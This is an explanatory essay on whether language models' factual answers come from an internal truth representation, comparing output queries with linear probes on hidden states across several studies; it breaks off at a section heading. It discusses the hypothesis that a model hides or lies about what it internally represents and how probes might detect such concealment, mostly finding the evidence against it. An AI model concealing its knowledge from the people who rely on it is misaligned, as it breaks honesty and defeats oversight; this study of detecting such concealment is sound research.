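# Do language models' factual predictions come from an internal representation of truth or from separate prediction pathways?

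## Two ways to measure what a model takes to be true

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its training text contains many facts, so it can answer factual questions, and researchers have two ways to measure which answer it favours. With a query, they ask the model a question and compare the probabilities it assigns to the candidate answers. With a probe, they train a small classifier on the numbers computed inside the network to estimate whether a statement or answer is correct. The two methods often give different answers to the same question, which is called query-probe disagreement, and the probe is often more accurate.

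*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how the two measures can disagree with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model puts a high probability on "yes", but a probe on the same model's internal activations favours "no", which is correct, since Sting is a musician who was once in a band named the Police. The network may hold a single representation of what is true, with something going wrong between it and the output, or it may reach factual answers by several computations at once, only some of which the probe picks up.

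### From a question to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer computes at one token position is the hidden state at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

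new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately, transforming the information there and often retrieving facts. In the Sting example, attention can carry information about "Sting" and "police officer" forward to the last token of the question, while MLPs along the way add associations the model learned in training. Every component adds its output to the same running total, so the final hidden state is a sum of many contributions, some of which may push towards "yes" and others towards "no".

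At the last token of the question, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 3 and "no" a logit of 2, so the logit margin, the difference between them, is 1. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e² about 7.4, "yes" receives 20.1/27.5, or 73%, of the probability on these two tokens. A researcher who queries the model records "yes, 73%". A margin of 0.1 would also have produced "yes", but with much less confidence.

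### From hidden states to a probe

To build a probe, a researcher starts from questions with known answers. The researcher appends a candidate answer to each question, runs the model over the whole text, and saves the hidden state at one chosen layer and position, usually the last token. The label is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was not, so the Sting question yields one example of each kind. A linear probe computes

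p(correct) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights (one for each number in h), b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the results fit the labels as well as they can, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on questions that were absent from its training set. If it gives 0.2 to "yes" and 0.6 to "no", dividing each by their sum turns the pair into 25% and 75%, which a query's probabilities can stand beside.

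The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If true and false statements separate along it, it is called a truth direction. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "belief direction". The simplest way to find one, from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), is to subtract the average hidden state of false statements from the average hidden state of true ones. If hidden states had only two numbers, with a true average of (3, 1) and a false average of (1, 1), the truth direction would be (2, 0). A new statement at (2.6, 5) would count as true, because its first number is above the halfway point of 2 and its second number has no effect. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and truth need not lie along a single direction in them. The broader term "truth representation" covers anything in the hidden states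 that lets a probe distinguish true statements from false ones.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a probe or a query, so calibration and AUC also matter. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If 100 answers each carry a probability of 70%, about 70 should be right. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Suppose two correct answers score 0.95 and 0.90, and two incorrect ones score 0.80 and 0.70. The AUC is 1.0 because both correct answers score higher than both incorrect ones. But accuracy depends on the cut-off. It is 50% with a cut-off of 0.5, which accepts all four answers, and 100% with a cut-off of 0.85. Calibration is poor because the scores average 84% and only half the answers are correct.

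Azaria and Mitchell (2023) report a milder case of this in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They had OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook, write 245 factual sentences, and human judges rated about half of them false. Their best classifier on the model's hidden states sorted 64% of the sentences correctly with a cut-off of 0.5, although its AUC, which measures ranking independently of any cut-off, was 0.76. When they used part of the sentences to set the cut-off, which averaged 0.88, accuracy on the rest was 71%, so the classifier ranked the sentences better than its accuracy at 0.5 suggested.

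### Before the answer and after it

A query and a probe usually measure the model at different points. The query uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the answer appears. The probe normally uses a hidden state from a second run, in which the researcher has already written the answer into the text. Marks and Tegmark, for example, take theirs at the punctuation mark that ends a complete statement. The probe therefore has the answer as additional evidence.

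*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the truth signal arises from a comparison between the model's predicted answer and the answer in the text. After "The capital city of France is", the model has formed an internal prediction of "Paris". The next token either matches or clashes with that prediction, and the two outcomes leave different patterns in the hidden state. In the paper's one-layer toy transformer, a match makes the contributions of the prediction and the token partly cancel, and the normalisation step turns the difference in size into a linear separation of true from false. If this proposal is right, a truth probe has nothing to detect until the answer appears in the text. The gap between the two measures is narrower for yes-no questions, because the question already contains the claim being judged.

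The probability of a whole statement is a third quantity, easily confused with a query. It is the product of the probabilities of all the words in the statement, so long sentences and rare words lower it whether or not the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between truth and log probability in LLaMA-2-70B, a model from Meta. It was 0.85 for statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" and −0.63 after they inserted "not". A model that predicts text well must often give a high probability to a false continuation. For example, the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France.

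### The early comparisons

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out to find a truth direction without any labels. They completed each question with both answers, for instance "Yes" and "No", and had a linear probe give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimised two penalties:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

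The left-hand penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its opposite. The right-hand penalty discourages the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both, which gives a penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, this probe reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for plain queries. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

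Burns and colleagues shifted the cut-off between the two answers so that each came up half the time. This raised the queries' accuracy to 67.2% and cut the unlabelled probe's lead by more than half. The datasets tested sentiment, topic and story endings more than the recall of facts.

Another experiment put wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. For UnifiedQA, the only model this clearly affected, query accuracy (after the cut-off correction) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while probe accuracy stayed at 83.8%. Prefixes with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. That makes the result weaker evidence for a truth representation that survives a corrupted output. A probe on the hidden states of the decoder, the half of the network that produces the output, also fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the queries.

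Azaria and Mitchell reported a wider gap. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained a small non-linear classifier on hidden states from five of the topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Prompting OPT-6.7b for a verdict, or comparing the probabilities of "It is true that" and "It is false that" versions of a sentence, gave at most 56% on average. The fair comparison is therefore 71% against 56%, both for OPT-6.7b, which performed poorly when prompted for verdicts. GPT-4, with an ordinary prompt, correctly judged 84% of 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b.

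These results encouraged the view that a model can "know" something and fail to say it. Burns and colleagues aimed to discover "what language models know, distinct from what they say", and the title of Azaria and Mitchell's paper refers to lying. But Azaria and Mitchell's explanations of false output do not involve concealment. A model produces one token at a time and cannot take any back. GPT-4 began a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest", a likely opening that left few true ways to finish, and continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The probability of a correct answer may also be split among many wordings, so that a single wrong wording is more likely than any of them, and random sampling sometimes selects an unlikely token. In each case, a classifier applied to the finished sentence could detect an error that the output process could not avoid.

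### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe's accuracy shows that a model's hidden states contain information from which truth can be worked out, but not that the model uses this information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limit to the procedure, in which researchers train the probe after the model, for a different task, and score it without considering the model's own predictions. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the hidden states.

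Current models also hold a lot of information that they don't use in their answers. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures of simple objects to three models that process both images and text, and asked whether a particular object was present. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered almost everything about the scene, including the colours and number of objects that the question didn't mention. The logits for "yes" and "no" held mostly information that affects the answer, such as how blurred the picture was. A probe for the number of background objects would therefore be very accurate without helping to explain the model's reply.

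Barez and colleagues list other ways a probe can succeed without finding what the model relies on. It may detect a feature that merely correlates with the property of interest, or, if the classifier is flexible enough, it may fit noise. A standard check for fitting noise is to shuffle the labels and retrain. When Azaria and Mitchell did this, their classifier's accuracy on its own training data fell from 86% to 62.5%, so it had not simply memorised its examples. However, this check doesn't test whether later layers use what the classifier found.

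### Three claims and two accounts

The statement that a model's answers "come from" its truth representation runs together three claims:

- The representation predicts the model's answers.
- It causes them.
- It is the only thing that causes them.

How well a probe predicts a model's answers depends on how often it matches them, right or wrong, and the probe's accuracy is a poor guide to that. Suppose that on yes-no questions the query is right 60% of the time and the probe 70%. They could agree on anywhere from 30% to 90% of the questions. Even close agreement would not show that the representation causes the answers, since one act of recall might produce both the output and a by-product that the probe detects. The representation could also contribute to every answer without predicting the answers well, if other contributions often outweigh it. The strongest claim is that the representation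 is the only cause of the model's factual answers. This implies that it is a cause, and a single other pathway that delivers factual answers would refute it.

A prediction pathway is a sequence of computations inside the model that leads to an answer, and two pathways are separate to the degree that one can fail while the other still works. If a single truth representation feeds a faulty output, the query and the probe should disagree in ways the fault explains, such as a bias towards "yes" on every question that a new cut-off corrects. Once the fault is corrected, the query should rank answers about as well as the probe and provide no information that the probe doesn't. Removing the representation from the hidden states, which is called ablation, should reduce the model to guessing on factual questions of every form. Concealment would be a special case in which a further computation overrides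 a confident and correct representation. The query and the probe should then give opposite answers, both with high confidence.

If factual predictions come from several pathways, the query should be right on some questions where the probe is unsure or wrong, and vice versa. No single correction should make the two agree, and combining them should be more accurate than using either alone. Ablation should damage only some answers, or it should impair the model's judgment of proposed answers while the model still produces correct ones. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between query and probe into three kinds and favoured this account for the models they tested.

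Neither set of observations settles the question on its own. If answers survive ablation, another pathway may be producing them, but as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may also hold a redundant copy of the same information elsewhere. Complementary errors could also arise without a second pathway. A linear probe may capture only part of a single truth representation, and querying the model would then give the right answer to some questions where the probe is unsure.

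## Three kinds of disagreement between probes and outputs

A probe's higher overall accuracy isn't enough to show that a model holds the right answer internally and outputs a false one, though Stephen Casper, who presented the work of Liu and colleagues in a talk, described how it can seem to. Suppose a model answers 70% of a dataset correctly and a probe on its hidden states gets 75%. These figures don't show how confident the probe and the model's outputs were, or whether the probe was right on every question the model answered correctly or on a different set.

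Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jacob Andreas therefore compared the two measures one question at a time. They used two small, old models, GPT2-XL (2019, about 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (2021, about 6 billion). Both were trained only to predict text, with no later training to follow instructions or please users.

### Sorting disagreements by confidence

For each question, Liu and colleagues took the probabilities that the query and the probe assigned to the correct answer. When one is plotted against the other, the two measures agree on questions near the diagonal, whether both are right or both are wrong. Disagreements lie away from the diagonal, and their position depends on how confident each measure is.

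In confabulation, the query puts a high probability on a wrong answer while the probe stays near 50%. In "deception", the query does the same, but the probe puts a high probability on the right answer. Heterogeneity is a pattern across many questions. The probe does better on some and the query on others, and usually one of the two is somewhat uncertain. The numbers in this table are invented to show where each kind would lie.

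| Kind | Query's probability for the correct answer | Probe's probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Confabulation | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| "Deception" | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Heterogeneity, question A | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| Heterogeneity, question B | 0.85 | 0.45 |

In the Sting example, querying the model gives a high probability for "yes". If the probe assigns 55% to "no", the case is confabulation; at 95%, it is "deception". Casper remarked that the word belongs in quotation marks. Two probabilities can't show whether a model intends to deceive, and a model that repeats a popular misconception from its training text could produce similar probabilities to one trained to mislead.

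Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. The plots were roughly symmetrical about the diagonal, with no notable cluster of cases where the probe was confidently correct and the output was confidently wrong. Such a cluster should have appeared if the models had been concealing answers that the probes could detect.

The absence of "deception" cases is stronger evidence when the probe is often confident. Suppose a calibrated probe is right on 62% of yes-no questions. Its average confidence must then also be 62%, and since its confidence in the answer it favours can't fall below 50%, it can reach 90% on at most 30% of the questions. A weak probe will therefore find few cases of "deception" whatever the model is doing. This makes the result most informative on datasets where the probe is accurate, and its accuracy differs greatly across the three datasets that Liu and colleagues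 used.

### What the accuracies mean on each dataset

BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is a set of 16,000 yes-no questions that people typed into Google, such as "Are there blue whales in the Atlantic Ocean?" Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and 62% of the answers are "yes". Liu and colleagues' accuracies on BoolQ are all near 62%, so neither the query nor the probe did much better than answering "yes" every time. The task was learnable, since the best model that Clark and colleagues fine-tuned reached 80.4%, compared with 90% for human annotators.

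BoolQ also shows how a probe can be well calibrated without distinguishing true claims from false ones. A probe that gave "yes" a probability of 62% on every question would perfectly match the actual frequency of "yes" answers. If the query was often confidently wrong, comparing it with this probe would produce many cases of apparent confabulation.

CREAK consists of 13,000 claims about people, things and ideas, such as "Harry Potter can teach classes on how to fly on a broomstick." About half are true, and Liu and colleagues' queries scored close to chance. A probe has an advantage here that has little to do with the model's knowledge, because it learns from labelled examples. In *CREAK*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies alone, without a language model, and it reached 60.3%. The word "and" was more common in true claims, and "not" and "only"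 were more common in false ones. They also fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa Large, on claims with the entity names removed. It still judged 67.3% correctly, compared with 80.3% when the names were included. A probe on CREAK could therefore beat a chance-level query by some margin just by learning how crowdworkers phrase true and false claims.

The clearest results are on SciQ, a set of 13,700 multiple-choice science exam questions written by crowdworkers. *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* (Welbl, Liu and Gardner, 2017) introduced the dataset. With GPT-J, the query was right 84.1% of the time and the probe 88.6%. Both measures clearly contain information about the answers, and the 4.5-point gap is about the size of the one in Casper's illustration.

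### Calibration and the price of labels

Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage over queries to better calibration on uncertain answers, rather than to a larger share of confident, correct answers. The probes' probabilities matched how often answers were correct more closely than the queries' did.

Better calibration does not by itself produce more correct answers. Suppose a query gives its preferred answer 95% on each of 100 yes-no questions and is right on 60 of them. Lowering every 95% to 60% fixes the calibration but changes no answers, because an answer changes only when its probability crosses 50%. In the confabulation row of the table, the probe counts as correct because it gives the right answer 55%. This is weak evidence that the model represented the correct answer internally, since a calibrated probe is wrong on 45 of every 100 questions where it gives its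 preferred answer 55%.

Newer models still show a calibration gap, at least between probes and the confidence a model states in words. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the two using expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For a Qwen model on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the stated confidence had an error of 0.661, an average gap of 66 percentage points. A probe trained only on TriviaQA, another question set, had a lower error than the stated confidence on every benchmark in the comparison.

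However, labelled examples were used to train the probe but not to adjust the model's stated confidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) narrows this difference with Platt scaling, which uses a few labelled examples to fit a slope and an offset to each set of confidence scores. After scaling, scores from the model's outputs generally had a lower calibration error than the probes. A linear probe still had a slightly better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

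The same imbalance affects the accuracies that Liu and colleagues report. Their probe learned from many labelled examples of the task, while the query had none. To even this out, they fine-tuned the whole of GPT2-XL on labelled examples from each dataset and then queried it. The fine-tuned queries were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, but the probe remained 1.7 points more accurate on BoolQ. Casper said that unpublished experiments with probes trained without labels, like those of Burns and colleagues, gave the same kind of result.

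Fine-tuning, though, favors the output over the probe, because it can adjust all 1.5 billion weights in GPT2-XL, whereas a linear probe on one of the model's hidden states has 1,601. The fine-tuned network may learn patterns in the data that the original lacked, so its score doesn't measure what the original output contained. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) predicts that fine-tuning will overtake probes when labels are plentiful because it is more flexible. The experiment does show that a probe's lead over a zero-shot query is poor evidence of knowledge that the output cannot express. A fairer test would give the query only one or two adjustable numbers, such as a new cut-off. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) attributes most of the gap in its own experiments to an offset in the cut-off.

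A probe with many labels might learn to solve the task itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tests this with sums. Probes recovered the correct result more than 90% of the time, even when the model went on to output a wrong one. They might have read a result that the model had computed, or read the numbers to be added and learned to add them. A probe that did its own arithmetic should succeed at any layer where the numbers are readable, but the probes found the result reliably only in deeper layers, which suggests that the model had computed the sum. Factual questions rarely allow such a clean check, because they have no separate operands to look for.

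### Similar accuracies, different successes

Calibration and labels may explain why probes score higher, but not why queries are sometimes right on questions that probes get wrong. Suppose there are 100 questions, each with two possible answers.

| | Query right | Query wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 66 | 13 |
| Probe wrong | 10 | 11 |

The query gets 76 questions right and the probe 79, but they disagree on 23, and someone who could always tell which to trust would get 89 right. The same totals could also arise if both were right on 76 questions and the probe alone was right on another three. The query would then add no correct answers to the probe's, and the results would fit well with the idea that a single representation is distorted on its way to the output.

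Each measure can succeed where the other fails even if their sources aren't independent. In the invented counts, both measures fail on 11 questions, compared with about 5 if their errors were independent, so they share some difficulties but not others.

Liu and colleagues tested for complementary successes by combining the measures in an ensemble, a weighted average of the two probabilities for each answer:

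p(ensemble) = λ · p(probe) + (1 − λ) · p(query)

The ensemble equals the probe when λ is 1 and the query when λ is 0. At λ = 0.5, it averages their probabilities. In both heterogeneity rows of the earlier table, the correct answer has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.85, which average to 0.65. The ensemble therefore gets both questions right, although the query alone would miss question A and the probe alone would miss question B. In the confabulation row, 0.10 and 0.55 average to 0.325, so the ensemble is wrong. Averaging helps when the correct measure is also the more confident one.

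In four of the six combinations of model and dataset, the ensemble was more accurate than either measure alone. On SciQ with GPT-J it reached 90.5%, against 88.6% for the probe and 84.1% for the query. If each question offers only two answers, the average can't be right when both measures are wrong, because both give the correct answer a probability below 0.5. The gain of 1.9 points over the probe would then mean that the query was right and the probe wrong on at least 1.9% of all questions. With more answers, the average can occasionally be right when both measures are wrong, if each ranks the correct answer second behind a different wrong answer.

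A small gain from the ensemble may also come from how λ was chosen. Since λ can be set to reproduce either measure, the best ensemble on a given set of questions is always at least as accurate on that set as the better of the two measures. A gain shows that the measures complement each other only if it holds on questions that weren't used to choose λ.

### From complementary successes to separate pathways

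Casper took these results to mean that queries and probes have "different prediction pathways". Spelled out, the argument to that conclusion runs as follows.

1. The query is right on some questions where the probe is wrong, as well as the reverse.
2. If the model had a single truth representation, which the probe read well and the output spoiled, the query would be right only where the probe was right too.
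3. The query must therefore draw on information that the probe does not capture.
4. The query measures the model's own answer, so this information helps to produce the model's answers.
5. The model therefore reaches some factual answers through a pathway separate from the representation that the probe reads.

"Pathway" can mean either a procedure for getting a prediction out of a model or a computation inside the network. Querying and probing are certainly different procedures, since the researcher adds the probe from outside. This difference is enough to support Casper's main point, that a more accurate probe doesn't show that the model is lying. The conclusion in step 5 is about computations inside the network, which requires much more support and faces four objections.

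### A linear probe may miss part of the representation

Step 2 assumes that the probe reads everything in the truth representation, which may be false. Suppose the representation consists of two numbers, and a statement is true when their sum is positive. Because its training data was limited, the probe uses only the first number, while the output depends mostly on the second. For a true statement at (2, −1), the probe is right and the query is wrong, and at (−1, 2) the results are reversed. Averaging the two measures corrects both errors, even though a single computation produced both numbers and disrupting it would make both measures unreliable.

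Evidence from newer models weakens one version of this objection. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They reduced the hidden states to the two to eight dimensions that best separated correct from incorrect answers, then tried several non-linear classifiers in those dimensions. Across nine models, the non-linear classifiers came within 0.02 AUC of a linear probe. So if a linear probe misses something, the reason is probably not a curved boundary between correct and incorrect answers within those dimensions.

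But Cho and colleagues chose the dimensions with a linear method, at the last token of the text. Their classifiers could not have detected information in other layers, at other tokens or in a form that the linear method missed. The objection therefore still applies to Liu and colleagues, whose probe was a single linear classifier. The query might have answered the extra questions correctly by drawing on a part of the same representation that the probe never learned to use.

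### Averaging two noisy readings helps anyway

Combining imperfect judgments often improves accuracy, even when they concern the same evidence. *LENS* (2025), which combines answers from several language models, traces the study of this effect to 1785. A simple calculation shows how well this effect can explain the SciQ result.

We can treat each question as a choice between two answers, with one signal of strength 1 pointing to the correct one. The query and the probe each measure this signal with a normally distributed error. If the standard deviation of the error is 1 for the query and 0.83 for the probe, they are right 84.1% and 88.6% of the time, which are their accuracies for GPT-J. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two measurements is right about 94% of the time. The ensemble of Liu and colleagues was right 90.5% of the time, which this calculation reproduces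 if the errors have a correlation of about 0.45. So a single signal, measured twice with partly correlated errors, is enough to account for all three observed accuracies.

A neural network computes an answer's probability deterministically, so the "errors" must have causes. One might be how common an answer's words are, which can push the output towards a wrong answer without carrying any information about truth. Such an influence is part of the process that produces the answer, but it isn't a second route to correct answers. To establish a second route, researchers would have to show that the output was right because of information absent from the shared signal.

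*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses a more demanding method than a plain average. It puts the probe's score into a regression with the probability of the answer and the confidence the model states in words. As a control, it uses a separate classifier given only word frequencies and text lengths. This design can show whether hidden states contain information that the outputs don't, and whether the wording of the text could have supplied that information.

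Differences in question difficulty can also make probe results misleading. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers repeatedly. After controlling for difficulty, hidden states from early in the model's reasoning added little to predictions of which questions it would get right, but they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Recognising hard questions can't by itself explain Liu and colleagues' gains, because their ensemble has to choose between answers to one question. The simpler explanation, that averaging cancels errors, is still possible.

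### The two measures see different text

The probe's input usually also includes the candidate answer, so some disagreements may arise only because the same network responds differently to different inputs. Burns and colleagues used 8 to 13 prompts per dataset to reduce the effect of wording. If averaging query results from two differently worded prompts raised accuracy as much as averaging a query result with a probe result, the gain from adding the probe would be no reason to infer that it uses a separate pathway.

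One way to narrow the difference is to let the output judge a proposed answer, as the probe does. Researchers show the model a question with an answer, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability it assigns to "true", called P(True). Cho and colleagues found that probes and P(True) performed about equally well on standard question sets, including SciQ. The probes were far better only on TruthfulQA, whose questions were chosen to invite common misconceptions. Letting the output see a proposed answer may therefore be enough to match a probe on questions like those in SciQ, at least in these newer models, but a difference remains on misconceptions.

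The opposite approach is to move the probe to where the output forms. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) put a yes-no question after a passage and gave it to a version of GPT-4o. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model would answer. One task was detecting incorrect answers to SimpleQA questions, for which they built a set of 10,000 labelled examples. Across their tasks, they found that the model's own zero-shot answer was a reasonable baseline, but that probes could substantially outperform it given enough training data. Probes and outputs can therefore differ in accuracy even with the same text and token position, although the probes again had the advantage of labels.

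At that position, the logit margin between "yes" and "no" is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final hidden state, where the weights are the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix. A linear probe on the same hidden state is another weighted sum, so the two can disagree only because their weights and cut-offs differ, and one vector can hold the information for both. Their disagreement shows that the model's output weights are not the best ones for the task, which is compatible with any number of earlier pathways.

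### Nobody traced a pathway

Even if the query and the probe carried independent information about the answer, a probe's success alone doesn't show what the model uses, and Liu and colleagues did not trace either kind of information through the network. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) makes the same distinction about its own probes, which measure available information "without identifying the computation used by the model's own output head."

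That paper also shows that a probe can fail for superficial reasons. Its probes learned to predict labels from hidden states under one prompt, with F1 scores between 0.77 and 0.83. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels. When a prompt adapted through training replaced the original, the scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Padding of the same length also lowered them. The hidden states no longer matched what the probes had learned, but this alone doesn't show that the model was solving the task differently. Similarly, if a probe fails on a question that the model answers correctly when queried, that alone doesn't show that the model has a second pathway.

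Kevin Liu's master's thesis, *Truthfulness in Large Language Models* (2023), comes closer to testing whether the output uses what the probe finds. It reports that a linear probe on the last hidden layer improved accuracy by reducing confidence in incorrect answers, but was less effective when used to perturb the model towards correct ones. If the output depended strongly on the direction the probe had found, perturbing the model along it should have helped more. But a crude perturbation can fail even when the output does depend on the representation, and little computation remains after the last layer for the perturbation to affect. To establish that there are separate pathways, researchers have to disrupt parts of the network and see which answers stay the same, as circuit studies do.

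### What survives

The argument that accuracy gaps between probes and outputs are not lies is well supported for the two models. In most disagreements, the probe, the output or both were uncertain, and fine-tuned queries were more accurate than the probe on two of the three datasets. This doesn't rule out concealment in models trained differently. The absence of a "deception" cluster on BoolQ is also weak evidence, because the probe's accuracy there barely exceeded the base rate.

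The probe and the query also remain complementary, most clearly on SciQ with GPT-J, where adding the query to the more accurate probe improved on the probe alone. The probe therefore doesn't capture everything in the model's answers. What it misses may be a second pathway, an unread part of one representation, or a second noisy reading of the same signal. Averaging probabilities cannot show which, because an ensemble could outperform the probe in all three cases.

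## When the output holds the right information but the threshold is wrong

A probe can be far more accurate than a query even when the output carries most of the information that the probe detects. A yes-no answer depends on whether one number falls above or below a fixed threshold. If the number is above the threshold on every question, the model always answers "yes", however well the number separates true claims from false ones. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli report that the smallest model they tested answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions in a balanced test, and that adjusting the threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

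### One number decides a yes-no answer

When researchers restrict the model to the tokens YES and NO and take the likelier one, the answer is YES if the logit margin (YES minus NO) is above zero and NO if it is below. If a false claim has a higher margin than a true one, no threshold classifies both correctly. But the margin may be higher for every true claim than for every false one and still be on the wrong side of zero for some claims.

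The margins in this table are invented to illustrate a bad threshold.

| Statement | Truth | Margin | Answer | Margin minus 3 | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | True | 5 | YES | 2 | YES |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | True | 4 | YES | 1 | YES |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | False | 2 | YES | −1 | NO |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | 1 | YES | −2 | NO |

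With the original margins, the model gets two of the four statements right, no better than chance. But both true statements have higher margins than both false ones, so the margin's AUC is 1.0. Subtracting 3 from every margin keeps the ranking and makes all four answers correct. The threshold offset is the distance from zero to the average margin, measured in standard deviations of the margins. The average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the offset is 1.9 standard deviations.

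If the margins of Ottawa and Toronto were swapped, the AUC would fall to 0.75, and no threshold would give more than three correct answers.

A bad threshold can make a model seem to be hiding what it knows. The margin of 2 for Toronto gives "yes" a probability of 88%. If a probe confidently favoured "no", this would count as "deception" under Liu and colleagues' scheme. But the claim about Toronto already scores lower in the output than both true claims, and anyone who can see the logits can correct the answer. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the probes' advantage to better calibration, and a large threshold offset is a calibration error big enough to change answers.

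### Telling a bad threshold from missing information

The model computes the margin from its final hidden state, and the answer from the margin. Each step can lose information about the truth but cannot add any. Villuri and colleagues therefore compare the accuracy of the answers with the AUC of the margin and the AUC of a probe. When the answers are no better than chance, the two AUCs distinguish three cases.

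| Case | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | High | High | A new threshold |
| Misalignment | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the hidden states |
| Absence | Low | Low | Nothing that reads the existing hidden states linearly |

"Misalignment" here refers to geometry. The margin depends on only one direction in the final hidden state, so if true and false claims differ along another direction, a probe can separate them even though the margin doesn't. Villuri and colleagues also call this case concealment, but it doesn't require the model to intend to conceal anything. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) likewise attribute the fault to a mismatch inside the network, between the subspaces for knowledge and for prediction.

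### The model that always said yes

Villuri and colleagues used logical proofs to get exact labels. They used 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 proofs. They gave the model the premises and a candidate conclusion and prompted it for a one-word answer on whether the conclusion followed. Each proof appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning. Most changes added or removed a negation, and others swapped two items, such as which piece of software had been built and which had been tested.

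They trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for all 30. A probe therefore couldn't succeed by memorising which conclusions belong to a familiar proof. They fitted the new threshold in the same way. The results for three sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, were:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
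| Accuracy, answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Margin AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy with one fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The smallest model's margin was positive on every trial, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so its answers contained no information about validity. But the margin was higher for a random valid conclusion than for a random invalid one 89% of the time. Most of the information the probe found had therefore reached the output.

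Moving the threshold didn't require labelled examples, as training a probe does. Setting it at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0% accuracy. The probe was right on 89.8% of the trials, so the new threshold closed about 31 points of the 40-point gap between the model's original accuracy and the probe's.

The remaining gap in the smallest model came from the direction the output depends on. Relative to their spread, valid and invalid conclusions were 75% as far apart along that direction as along the probe's direction. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two separations were equal.

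The 8-billion-parameter model had a different problem. When it answered freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO, and these counted as errors. It answered 93.7% of the rest correctly. A probe would have appeared much more accurate than these answers, even though the model's margin was accurate and its threshold was well placed.

It is less clear how much of this signal reflects logical inference. A probe on the smallest model reached an AUC of 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, because it could often detect a false conclusion from its implausibility alone. But when false conclusions reused the words of the true one in different roles, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, so for those items the hidden states did contain information about whether the conclusion followed.

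### What moves the threshold

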